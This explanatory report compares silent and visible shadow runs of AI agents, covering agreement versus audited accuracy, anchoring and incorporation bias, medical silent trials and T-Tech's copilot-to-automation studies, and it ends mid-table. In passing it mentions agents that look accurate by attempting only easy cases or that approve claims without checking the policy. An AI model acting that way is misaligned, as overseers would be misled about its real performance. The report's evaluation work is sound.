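# Hidden and visible shadow runs of AI agents, and how seeing an agent's suggestions changes workers' answers

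## What a shadow run is and what it compares

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can act in other programs. It might look up a customer's order, check it against a policy and send a reply. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer support emails, route IT tickets, check invoices and assess insurance claims. Before an organisation lets an agent act by itself, it will often test the agent in a shadow run. The agent works on real cases while staff continue to make every decision that takes effect, and the organisation then compares the two sets of answers. Support desks tend to call their human staff "agents" too, so this report uses "agent" only for the AI system and calls the people "workers".

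Shadow runs are worth the trouble mainly because tests on prepared material miss things. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends trying an agent in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment in which nothing irreversible can happen, but acknowledges that no sandbox fully reproduces the real environment. *Shadow to Autopilot*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co from April 2026, describes a financial platform that found during a shadow run that its own software was silently corrupting the input on 18% of transactions. The post does not name the platform, so this is an anecdote, but a test set of clean examples could easily have missed the fault. Replaying old cases gets closer to real work, but *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help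 keep online services running, notes that replays of past incidents keep the benefit of hindsight, which is absent in a live case.

For each case, the organisation should record at least the agent's answer, the worker's final answer and the time of each. Most systems record more. *ConnectWise Agents Testing* (Feng, 2026) describes a product for IT service firms that logs what the agent predicted for a ticket, which fields it would have changed, and its reasoning. Plain, a customer-support platform, records the reply its agent would have sent, the reason it would have passed the case to a human, or that it would have left the message alone. Recording the cases an agent would have passed on or left alone is useful because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a system can look more accurate than it is by attempting only the easy cases. An evaluation should therefore report how many cases the agent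 attempted and how many it could have attempted.

In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) propose storing the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, calls to other software and results that came back. They argue that many failures show up only there. For example, an agent might approve a valid claim without ever opening the policy, which is a serious fault even though the answer is right. They also stress that agents are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce a different output on a second run. Because a later run may not reproduce a prediction, it makes sense to follow the advice in GitHub's *Safe Rollout* and save each prediction when the agent makes it.

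The record needs one more entry, and it is easy to leave out: whether the worker had access to the agent's answer.

### Silent and visible runs

A shadow run is visible if the worker on the case can see the agent's output before deciding, and silent otherwise. In a visible run, the output serves as a draft or suggestion that the worker may accept, edit or ignore.

A run is visible if the worker could see the agent's draft, even if they wrote a different reply, because nobody can establish afterwards how a glance at the draft affected what they wrote. People's judgements tend to move towards a value they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and a worker may not notice it happening.

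The test also concerns only the workers who handle the cases, so a run stays silent even if engineers and managers read the agent's output, as long as none of it reaches those workers. A draft that arrives after a worker has replied cannot have affected that reply, but it may affect the next one if the customer writes back. Plain's agent keeps adding entries to a conversation after a worker has answered, so one conversation can contain some replies that the agent could not have affected and others that it may have.

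The label "shadow mode" can refer to either a hidden or a visible run. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode*, a help page for a widely sold support product, describes an agent that "runs silently in parallel with human agents". This is a visible run under the test above. The agent sends nothing to the customer, but the worker sees its draft on the ticket as a highlighted private note, with a button that copies it into the reply editor. The worker can then edit, send, ignore or rate the draft.

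Feng uses the same name for the opposite arrangement. The agent doesn't add notes or comments to the ticket or change any of its fields. It writes its predictions to a separate log, which the evaluator opens in another program. The run is silent as long as the technicians who work the tickets don't read the log.

Other vendors offer the same arrangement under different names. Plain used to call its setting "Shadow" and now calls it "Test". The reply the agent would have sent appears in the conversation as a private entry that only the team can see. My AskAI, another support vendor, has an "internal notes mode" that works much like Freshdesk's.

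| Source | Name of the arrangement | Where the agent's output goes | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshdesk | Shadow mode | Private note on the ticket | Visible |
| Feng | Shadow mode | Separate log | Silent, if workers do not open the log |
| Plain | Test mode, formerly "Shadow" | Private entry on the conversation | Visible |
| My AskAI | Internal notes mode | Internal note in the helpdesk inbox | Visible |

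Software engineers also use "shadow" in other senses. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends shadow tests in which a new version of an agent runs on copies of live traffic alongside the version in service. Such a test compares two versions of the agent and involves no worker. GitHub uses the word for running an automated workflow that makes real changes to a disposable target, so that the workflow's developers can check that the changes go through properly.

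The general guidance doesn't clear this up, though much of it recommends shadow runs. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper for small and medium-sized companies, call shadow mode "the most important discipline" and schedule it for days 46 to 70 of a 90-day plan. They define it as running the agent without any autonomous external effect. Zhao and colleagues recommend a read-only shadow mode in which the agent investigates live alerts while humans keep the authority to make changes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security methods, describes shadow mode as running the agent on real inputs while blocking its side effects.

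All three definitions concern what the agent may do, so both silent and visible runs satisfy them. Two companies could therefore follow the same advice and get figures that are not comparable. Koch and Wellbrock hint at a visible run, since they want the trial to measure trust and to reveal the hidden work of employees correcting the agent, which employees could hardly do without seeing its output. But the paper does not say this explicitly. The tianpan.co post is more careful, using "shadow" only for output that never reaches users and "advisory" for a separate stage in which users see the output as a suggestion.

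### Agreement, accuracy and outcome

A shadow run yields a pile of paired answers, and there are three different things an organisation may want to learn from them.

Agreement is the share of cases in which the agent's answer matches the worker's final answer. It is easy to compute because both answers are already in the record. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer matches the audited answer, meaning the one established as correct by a check independent of both the worker and the agent. That check has to be paid for. The outcome is what happens to the case afterwards, such as whether the claimant appeals, the customer writes again, angrier than before, or the repaired server stays up.

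In practice, people often use agreement in place of the other two, which is understandable because human judgement is already the usual standard for agents. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents relied on people to check their agents' output. Checking whether an output is correct is different from noting that a worker gave the same answer, but the two are easily confused. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, describes a staged launch for a support agent where it first drafts replies that the support team edits and sends. The agent is ready for customers when the difference between drafted and sent replies stays small and the team's feedback is good. The first condition measures agreement in a visible run.

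The tianpan.co post tells teams to use the shadow stage to track how often the agent and the existing process disagree. To leave the stage, though, the agent must be more accurate than the existing process by a statistically significant margin. Disagreement data cannot show whether the agent meets that standard, because a disagreement does not reveal which of the two was wrong. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises having experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand for comparison, and adds that the result may show a need to retrain the agent or the humans.

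Auditing is also difficult. Huo and colleagues discuss the oracle problem, software testers' term for the difficulty of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. For an agent, several different responses to the same request may be equally acceptable, and which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. Two replies to a customer may have hardly a sentence in common and both be fine, so a check that accepts only one exact wording will understate the accuracy of both worker and agent. GitHub also warns against treating every later edit as the truth and suggests recording who or what made each correction. This record matters in a visible run because a colleague who corrects a case after reading the agent's note is not an independent check on the agent.

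Outcomes are the hardest of the three to get from a shadow run because only the worker's decision takes effect. When the agent would have decided differently, the consequences of its decision never occur. Zhao and colleagues account for this limit in their grades of evidence, which run from E0, an untested concept, to E4, a controlled comparison of outcomes. They put a shadow workflow at E3, along with user studies and live deployment of a component, and say that this grade "establishes that people use it, not that outcomes improved". Reaching E4 requires a trial that measures real consequences, such as one that lets the agent act on a small share of live cases.

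### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose an insurer puts 1,000 claims through a silent run. The answer to each claim is either approve or deny, and an auditor later determines the correct answer without seeing the worker's or the agent's. The figures are invented, but the task is real. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for insurance work, six language models and a group of human evaluators each judged whether claims were payable.

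The unassisted workers, meaning workers who decide without the agent's output, are right on 880 claims. The agent is right on 800.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker right | 720 | 160 | 880 |
| Worker wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The workers' accuracy is therefore 88% and the agent's is 80%. Worker and agent give the same answer on the 720 claims that both get right. They also match on the 40 that both get wrong, because each claim has only two possible answers and so only one wrong one. They therefore agree on 760 of the 1,000 claims, or 76%. On the other 240, the worker is right in 160 cases and the agent in 80.

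If the errors were independent, the worker and the agent would both be wrong on about 24 claims, which is 20% of the workers' 120 errors. The example uses 40 instead, assuming that some claim files are confusing enough to mislead both.

Now suppose the insurer skips the audit of the agent. It knows from past quality checks that its workers are right 88% of the time, and it knows that the agent agrees with them on 76% of claims. The workers are wrong on 120 claims. If *a* is the number of those claims that the agent gets right, *a* is between 0 and 120, and on the other 120 − *a* both are wrong and therefore agree. They agree on 760 claims in total, so both are right on 760 − (120 − *a*), or 640 + *a*. Adding the *a* claims that only the agent gets right, the agent is right on 640 + 2*a* claims. Its accuracy could therefore be anything from 64% to 88%, and the insurer has to audit at least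 a sample of the claims to narrow that range.

A high agreement rate isn't a safe target either. These workers got 120 of the 1,000 claims wrong, so an agent that was right on every claim would agree with them only 88% of the time. An agent that copied all their answers would agree 100% of the time but make the same 120 mistakes.

The 76% agreement depends on the run being silent and the question being yes-or-no. If the workers had seen the agent's answers, some of the 240 disagreements would probably have disappeared, even though the agent was no better. If each claim had many possible answers, as it does when the insurer must also decide how much to pay, two wrong answers would seldom match. Most of the 40 shared errors would then count as disagreements, and agreement would fall towards 72%, even if the workers were still right on 880 claims, the agent on 800 and both on 720.

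## The case for hiding the agent's output from workers

Medical researchers have made the fullest case for silent runs, which they call silent trials. The software they test is usually simpler than an agent and often gives a single prediction per patient, but its output is hidden from workers in the same way.

### Silent trials in medicine

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), from a children's hospital in Toronto, is an early statement of the case for hiding output from workers. It reports a test of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model's task was to tell early which cases would need surgery and which would clear up without treatment.

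From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each clinic visit, recorded its predictions, and later looked up which patients had gone on to have surgery. The clinicians did not see the predictions, "to avoid influencing clinical decision-making".

The model failed badly. The table gives its sensitivity (the share of obstructed kidneys it flagged), its specificity (the share of unobstructed kidneys it did not flag) and its AUROC (the probability that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one). Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.50.

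| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after repairs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged all 523 kidneys, 387 of which were unobstructed. The main cause was that the team had trained the model on JPEG images but was now giving it PNGs. Re-saving the images as JPEGs restored most of its performance. The team had also suspected an age difference, because these patients were younger on average than those in the training data, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney hardly helped. The team found the file-format fix using the first trial's data, so the second trial, with 711 new observations, is better evidence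 that it worked.

A visible run would probably have exposed the fault just as fast, since clinicians would soon have noticed a program that flagged every kidney. But hiding the output protected patients, because no clinician could act on a false alarm. It also protected the data. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, a decision that Kwong and colleagues acknowledge varies with the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. If, for example, surgeons had seen the flags and operated on 40 more kidneys as a result, those 40 would have counted as obstructed. The share of flags that looked correct would have risen from 26% to 34% without any improvement in the model.

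McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, a commentary for *Nature Medicine*, argue for silent trials more broadly. They introduce CANAIRI, an international group that is developing guidance on such trials. They think medicine mostly lacks local evidence, meaning evidence that a tool works safely and fairly in the hospital that wants to use it. A silent trial can supply this evidence. It also lets the hospital check data security, choose the score at which a patient counts as high-risk, and see whether the tool fits into the working day.

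They define a silent trial as installing the AI in the systems where it will operate, without affecting patient care. This is stricter than the general definitions of shadow mode for agents, which also include visible runs. A prediction can affect care if the treating doctor reads it, even if the software does nothing else, so in practice the medical definition requires hiding predictions from that doctor.

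*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University and published in *Nature Health* in 2026, covered articles from 2015 to 2025. The search produced 891 articles, of which 75 described a silent evaluation, meaning a test on new patients, in the setting where the tool would be used, with no effect on their care. The papers differed widely in what researchers called these trials, why they ran them and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical measures such as AUROC or precision (the share of flags that are correct). Far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical truth on site, and those checks varied a lot in thoroughness.

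Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used metrics with no clinical use. No formal guidelines exist yet for running a silent trial. McCradden, a co-author, would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting an AI tool.

The review is a warning to anyone who thinks that hiding the output is enough, since somebody still has to audit the answers.

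### The argument from independence

Put as premises, the case for a silent run goes like this:

1. A fair comparison of agent and worker needs two answers that each reached independently.
2. A worker who sees the agent's output first may give an answer that depends on it.
3. An untested agent should not influence live decisions.
4. So the organisation should hide the agent's output from the workers on the cases until it has tested the agent.

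The first two premises support an argument about measurement, and the third supports one about safety. Either argument would be a reason to hide the output even if the other failed.

The measurement argument is much older than AI agents. Researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test, which they call the index test, by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. When an organisation judges its agent by the agreement rate, the agent is the index test and the worker's final answer is the reference standard. *QUADAS-2* (2011), a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests, explains that such comparisons assume that the reference standard is always right, and therefore that every disagreement is the index test's mistake.

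The assumption is already unreliable when the worker decides alone, and it is even less reliable when the worker has seen the agent's answer. Medical researchers have names for two ways this can happen.

Review bias arises when the person interpreting one test result knows the other. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. The study's report did not indicate whether the radiologists knew the ultrasound results when they read the venograms. A radiologist who knows the ultrasound was positive may search the venogram harder for a clot and so find one more often.

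Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated helps decide the diagnosis it is compared with. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a malfunctioning shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to replace or repair the shunt, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so the scans were partly compared with their own results. Pavlou and colleagues accept that the researchers had no independent standard to use, and say that this bias is common wherever the reference is clinical judgement.

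A visible run can produce both review bias and incorporation bias. If a worker reads the agent's draft, investigates the case and writes a reply from scratch, the risk is review bias. If the worker sends the draft unchanged, incorporation bias is complete, because the agent's answer is being compared with itself.

### How strong the medical evidence is

Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) warn in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that knowing other results can produce "artificially high agreement" between tests. They add that if the people who set the reference diagnosis have seen the result of the test being evaluated, the reported accuracy will be too high. Tests that require subjective interpretation are especially vulnerable to this bias.

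It is less clear how large these biases are. In *Updating QUADAS*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues collected the research on bias in diagnostic studies while revising the checklist. They counted seven studies that found an effect of review bias and five that did not, and rated the evidence "adequate", the middle of their three positive grades. One analysis of 184 diagnostic studies found higher accuracy where researchers had not blinded the readers, but two others, covering 487 and 705 studies, found no effect of blinding. For incorporation bias, Whiting and colleagues found only one study with empirical evidence and rated the evidence "some".

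These mixed results are still compatible with the second premise. Analyses of hundreds of studies combine tests that require little judgement, such as a laboratory reading, with tests that require a lot, such as interpreting a faint shadow on a scan, so a real effect in the second group could easily be lost. But the mixed results do mean that nobody can take a correction from medicine and apply it to a support desk. The *QUADAS-2* guidance lets reviewers drop a blinding question when the index test is objective. By the same reasoning, a worker who checks whether an invoice total matches a purchase order is less likely to be swayed by the agent's answer than one who decides whether a complaint deserves a refund.

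Cohen and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether blinding is desirable, although some people cite the STARD guidelines in its favour. They ask researchers to report who knew what. Knowing a patient's history may bias a doctor who reads a scan, but doctors also have that history when they read scans in practice.

### What independence requires

The worker's answer must also be hidden from the agent, which is easy to get wrong in a silent run. If an organisation runs its agent overnight on the day's tickets, each ticket may already contain the worker's reply, the category the worker chose and the customer's thanks, so an agent that reads all this sees the answer. *QUADAS-2* requires reviewers to ask whether each test was interpreted without knowledge of the other's results. Under its guidance, the index test is safe if it always comes before the reference standard. The equivalent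 for an agent is to run it on the case as it stood before the worker touched it.

The first premise is also too broad. If an auditor establishes the correct answer without seeing either the agent's output or the worker's, the organisation can measure the agent's accuracy in a visible run too, as long as the agent answers before the worker does. The agent's output may have changed the worker's answer, but it can't have affected the auditor's. A visible run still can't show how accurate the workers would have been without the agent. Keeping the worker's answer independent of the agent's therefore matters most when the organisation grades the agent against the worker's answer, or when it wants a baseline for unassisted workers.

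An audit that covers only part of the cases can bring the problem back, for example if it checks only the disagreements and assumes that matching answers are right. Researchers on diagnostic tests call this verification bias, which arises when the result of the test being studied affects which patients get the full check. In the earlier example of 1,000 insurance claims, worker and agent disagreed on 240 claims and made the same mistake on 40. An insurer that audited only the 240 would count the 40 shared mistakes as correct, and would put the agent's accuracy at 84% instead of 80% and the workers' at 92% instead of 88%. In a visible run the error could be larger, because a worker who adopts a wrong suggestion turns a disagreement into an agreement, which the audit would skip.

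Even in a well-run silent trial, workers' answers aren't perfectly independent of the agent, because workers may work differently if they know they're being compared with software. Also, when a case has several acceptable answers, the worker and the agent can give different ones without either being wrong. Neither problem is a reason to show workers the output, since their answers would then depend on what the agent suggested.

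### Keeping an untested agent out of live decisions

The safety argument would hold even if the organisation had a perfect audit. Kwong and colleagues say that researchers are ethically obliged to test clinical AI where the risk to patients is minimal. They cite a sepsis-warning model that many hospitals had adopted before an outside evaluation found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

Much medical software still reaches the market with little evidence of this kind. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials and found only three that had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

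How far this applies to a support desk or a claims department depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A wrong draft about opening hours does little harm, and the worker will probably catch it, but one that denies an insurance claim can leave a family without money for months. The worker's review may not be enough protection. The third premise is about influence, so leaving the decision to the worker does not satisfy it. The draft in a visible run is there to influence the worker, and before the run nobody knows how often it will be wrong.

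The safety argument for hiding an agent's drafts applies only until a silent run has shown that they are good enough to be worth reading, but the measurement argument applies for as long as the organisation wants to know what workers would have done without the agent.

### Does a silent run miss how people will use the agent?

Critics can fairly object that a silent run tests the agent alone, while in many organisations its eventual job is to help a worker. A silent run doesn't measure how long workers take to check the agent's drafts or how easily they spot its mistakes. A very accurate agent may be useless if its drafts take longer to check than to write, while workers may get a lot of help from a mediocre one whose mistakes they can spot at a glance.

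The medical advocates mostly agree. Kwong and colleagues make the silent trial the second of three stages, after the model is developed and before a clinical evaluation in which clinicians see its predictions. Without showing any predictions to the treating team, they also timed the application and found that a newcomer could get a prediction in under a minute. In their survey of patients' families, 68% of the 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care. These findings are useful for designing the tool, but questionnaire answers about software are weak evidence of how people will use it when they are busy.

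Others want to widen the silent trial itself. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes a plan for a "translational trial" that would also cover human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The trials in the 2026 scoping review paid relatively little attention to how people and software interact. But studying how workers respond to an agent's output requires showing it to them, and a silent run can do that only on closed cases or with staff who are not handling the live ones.

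The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how the organisation plans to use the agent. If the agent will handle routine cases by itself, the organisation needs to know how well it does alone, which a hidden run measures. If the agent will only ever write drafts for people, a hidden run can rule out a bad agent but can't show that a good one helps.

### Does the organisation pay twice?

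The other complaint is that during a silent run the organisation pays for both its workers and an agent to handle every case, and neither helps the other.

A hidden run duplicates less work than it seems to, because the workers would have handled those cases anyway, and running the agent costs money in a visible run too. The people who run and assess the trial add some cost. Kwong and colleagues think a hospital needs enough patients for such a trial, a research team with AI expertise, somewhere to store the data, and a senior clinician who can secure the funding. They give no cost figures, and much of the list would apply to any serious evaluation, including a visible one.

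A serious drawback of a silent run is that workers get no help from the agent's drafts. In the insurance example, the agent was right on 80 claims that the workers got wrong, but the workers didn't see its answers and 80 customers received the wrong decision. However, the agent was also wrong on 160 claims that the workers got right. Showing its answers would have reduced errors only if the workers could tell good suggestions from bad ones well enough to gain more from the 80 than they lost on the 160, and the insurer doesn't know either number before the run.

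The loss also depends on how long the run lasts. To estimate an agreement rate of about 76% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs roughly 780 cases. A large support desk may handle that many in a day or two, though it should spread the run over a few weeks to include the month-end rush and occasional outages. The hospital in Toronto needed five months to collect 523 observations. Rare but serious mistakes take many more cases to measure, which increases the loss from hiding the output.

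If the agent turns out to be bad, hiding its output deprives workers of little help. McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", based on experience at the same Toronto hospital, and argues that weeding out the failures at this stage lets a hospital concentrate on the tools that work. Working without the agent's drafts for a few weeks is a modest sacrifice for an organisation that doesn't yet know whether the agent is good.

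## The case for showing workers the agent's drafts

The best argument for a visible run is that many cases have several acceptable answers. In a silent run, the agent doesn't influence the worker's answer, but that answer may still be a poor standard for judging the agent. Comparing the agent's answer only with the one the worker happened to choose counts some good work as error.

### Two ways to resolve one ticket

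Suppose a customer of an online shop can't log in because the shop sends its security codes to a phone number she no longer has. The worker and the agent each have a sound way to help her.

| Step | Worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the customer's identity | Check the customer's identity |
| 2 | Replace the phone number on the account | Email her a one-time login link |
| 3 | Send a security code to the new phone | Ask her to enter the new number in her settings |
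| 4 | Confirm that she is logged in | Confirm that she is logged in |

Either way, she ends up logged in with the right number on file. A silent run records a disagreement if it compares whole sequences, and two matches out of four if it compares individual steps.

The later steps are hard to compare. Once the worker has replaced the number, the customer receives a code and writes back about it, so nobody can see how the customer would have responded to the agent's link. An evaluator can restart the agent from the point the worker has reached, but then the agent is continuing the worker's plan instead of its own.

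In a visible run, the agent suggests the login link at step 2. A worker who would have replaced the number first can see that the link would work just as well, and accept it.

The effect on the agreement rate can be large. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tickets have one correct resolution and the other 500 have two. If the worker and the agent never make a mistake, and each pick at random when there are two correct resolutions, they match on all of the first 500 tickets and about 250 of the rest. A flawless agent would therefore have an agreement rate of about 75%. The insurance agent in the earlier example had almost the same rate, 76%, even though it was wrong on a fifth of its claims.

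Written replies vary even more. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 partly synthetic patient messages. Using software, they estimated that starting from a colleague's reply would save a clinician only 24% of the editing, compared with 25–26% for drafts from the best language models. The clinicians overlapped much more, at 62%, in the kinds of thing they wrote, such as reassurance or a question about symptoms. Some of the differences may have been mistakes rather than matters of taste. Even so, a silent run that scored replies by overlap would rate a competent colleague about as low as a language model.

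An auditor who accepts either resolution would fix this problem in a silent run too. But the auditor would have to read the ticket from scratch, while a worker in a visible run has already read it. The argument is therefore strongest against silent runs that rely only on the agreement rate.

### From suggestions to automatic handling

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech used its support staff's reactions to suggestions to decide what to automate. The staff work in a program that combines the customer chat with forms and step-by-step procedures.

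The team first logged the staff's work, usually for about a week, recording what was on the screen, the last 30 chat messages and what the worker did next. They trained a fairly small language model on these logs to predict the next action. Then they switched on a "copilot mode" in which the model proposes actions as the worker handles the case. The model can carry out harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, but the worker must approve critical actions that affect the customer or the company, such as sending a message or closing the chat. A worker who rejects a suggestion does the work by hand until the next critical action, when the model takes over again. This stage is a visible run because workers still make every decision that reaches the customer.

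The team monitors the model through its acceptance rate, the share of suggested critical actions that workers accept. They consider this rate crucial because of the "multiple paths problem" seen in the login ticket. Over one week, workers accepted 92% of suggestions to transfer a chat, 87% of suggested clicks and 85% of suggestions to close a chat, but only 51% of suggested free-text messages. In offline tests, the model's action matched the recorded one only 65% of the time. The two sets of figures cover different mixes of actions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the share of valid alternatives. Some of the gap may also come from workers going along with suggestions.

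The team then trains a second model, the critic, on the accepted and rejected suggestions. The critic scores how likely a proposed critical action is to be right, and the system acts without approval only if the score reaches a threshold. The team sets that threshold so that workers would accept a target share of the actions that pass it, for example 90%. At first a person reviews the last step of every case. Later the system can finish cases by itself, and it hands over to a worker whenever the critic's score is too low. If quality drops for one type of issue, that type goes back to copilot mode.

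Borovkov and colleagues tested the result in three experiments that assigned customers to groups at random.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Worker time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone, then with selective automation | 15,500 | 227 s to 139 s | −39% |
| Older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 125 s to 105 s | −16% |
| A person confirms the last step, then no confirmation | 17,000 | 188 s to 150 s | −20% |

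They report the last change as 25%, but it is 20% when calculated from their figures in seconds. The system completed 45% of sessions without a worker. Reviewers scored conversations out of 100 in a blind review and found no significant difference in quality.

This is good evidence that a visible run can lead to automation that works, but it doesn't show that the run had to be visible, because the team did not try a silent one. The blind reviews were also essential, because the critic learns from what workers let through. If workers regularly let through a certain mistake, the critic will learn to do the same, and the 90% target will not reveal the problem.

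### Workers as an unreliable reference

Even when a case has only one right answer, the worker may not be the best source for it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a later paper from T-Tech (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), examines 2,760 replies that workers had sent to customers about a referral programme. The team used a language model to split the replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each one against the company's documents and the customer records available to the agent. The model could fully verify only 74.8% of the claims.

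The unverified quarter of the claims may still have been true. About half of them involved customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side, so the worker may have known more than the agent. But an agent that stuck to what it could verify would leave those claims out, and its shorter reply would count against it in a silent run.

Resembling the workers did not predict success well either. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent partly to match templates of workers' answers. It resembled the workers more closely than the version they eventually chose in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. On live traffic, though, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a worker, compared with 84.4% for the chosen version. Reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of the template-trained version's conversations, compared with 0.9% of the chosen version's.

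In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of deciding whether a language model can replace one of the people who label data. Their test takes three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. They checked the test's decisions in simulations, where the true labels are known. With 200 items and unrelated errors, models that were more accurate than the humans passed 98% of the time. When the humans tended to make the same mistake and the model did not, better models agreed less with the humans, and their pass rate fell to 91%.

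A habit shared by most workers can also make a good agent fail the test. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of labellers with different views of the right answer. When the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors. On the login ticket, an agent that prefers the email link would also be likely to fail in a team that nearly always replaces the phone number first.

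Agreement with people still has some value. On a set of photographs with known labels, eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test needs at least three human labels per item, and a shadow run normally has only one worker per case.

All this supports auditing more than it supports showing drafts. A worker with a mistaken habit may change their answer after seeing a correct suggestion, or may reject the suggestion. If they reject it, their mistake lowers the agent's acceptance rate, just as it would lower the agreement rate.

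### What developers and staff learn from edits

When workers can see and edit the agent's draft, their edits show developers what had to change. A hidden run produces two separate replies, and developers have to work out which differences matter. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from a language model's draft. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye, and a doctor corrected it to say that one does. Another told them to fast for six hours, and a doctor changed this to two.

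Corrections are also useful for training. Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 of them to their 170,000 logged examples. The model's accuracy rose from 15% to 26% on the kind of case where workers had rejected its suggestions, and stayed at 71% on ordinary cases.

But a worker may also edit a draft because they know something the agent could not have known. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 patient visits for which software had drafted the doctor's notes from a recording. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain added information that the software's inputs do not support, such as a recent test result. When they trained models on a partly synthetic set of such edits without filtering them, the models made more unsupported statements. The remedy is to give the agent access to the missing information, because training on these edits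 teaches it to write as if it had seen information it was never given.

Workers learn from a visible run as well. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use drafts only for the sections of a note where they find them reliable. Workers can't learn this from a silent run because they don't see the drafts. But Borovkov and colleagues concluded that staff need training in when to accept a suggestion and how to handle small changes.

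### Withholding a warning

A silent run hides the agent's output even when that output is correct and urgent. Suppose a customer asks how to return a gas heater and mentions, four lines down, that it makes her dizzy. The agent flags possible carbon monoxide poisoning. The worker skims the message and sends her a returns label, while the warning sits in a log that nobody reads until the end of the month. If she is harmed, the company will struggle to explain why it kept the warning from the worker handling her message.

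Medical researchers usually justify withholding a treatment in a trial on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether it helps. The same argument applies to withholding an untested agent's warnings, which may be as useless as those of the kidney model in Toronto.

The defence of hiding the agent's drafts gets weaker as the possible harm grows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tickets describe a real danger and workers miss two of them. The agent flags nine of the 10, including those two, along with 50 harmless tickets. About 85% of its flags are false alarms, but checking all 59 at five minutes each takes about five hours, which is worth spending to prevent two injuries. An agent's warnings can therefore be worth reading even when most of them are wrong. The company doesn't know these numbers before the run, but it knows which kinds of case could end in serious harm.

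This is a strong objection to a run in which nobody reads serious warnings in time, but it doesn't justify showing workers every draft. A colleague who is not handling the cases can check urgent warnings as they arrive and pass on the valid ones. The company should save the worker's answer from before the warning and treat the case as visible from then on. If it dropped these cases from the results, it would lose the ones in which the agent had been most useful.

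### What an accepted draft shows

A worker who accepts a draft after reading it may only have found it tolerable, and might have given a different answer alone. This is the main objection to treating a visible run as a test of the agent.

When the eye doctors could edit the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One doctor would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but left in the draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". In an acceptance rate, that counts as a success. The doctors' unaided answers averaged about 90 characters, compared with 335 for answers that started from a draft, so without the drafts they probably would not have written most of what they sent.

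Yet when other doctors from the same group rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, they found the ones based on drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. The drafts had changed what the doctors wrote and, by their colleagues' ratings, improved it. A worker might accept a draft in any of the four situations below.

| What the worker would have written alone | Silent run records | Visible run records, if the worker accepts |
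|---|---|---|
| The same answer | Agreement | Acceptance |
| A different answer, equally good | Disagreement | Acceptance |
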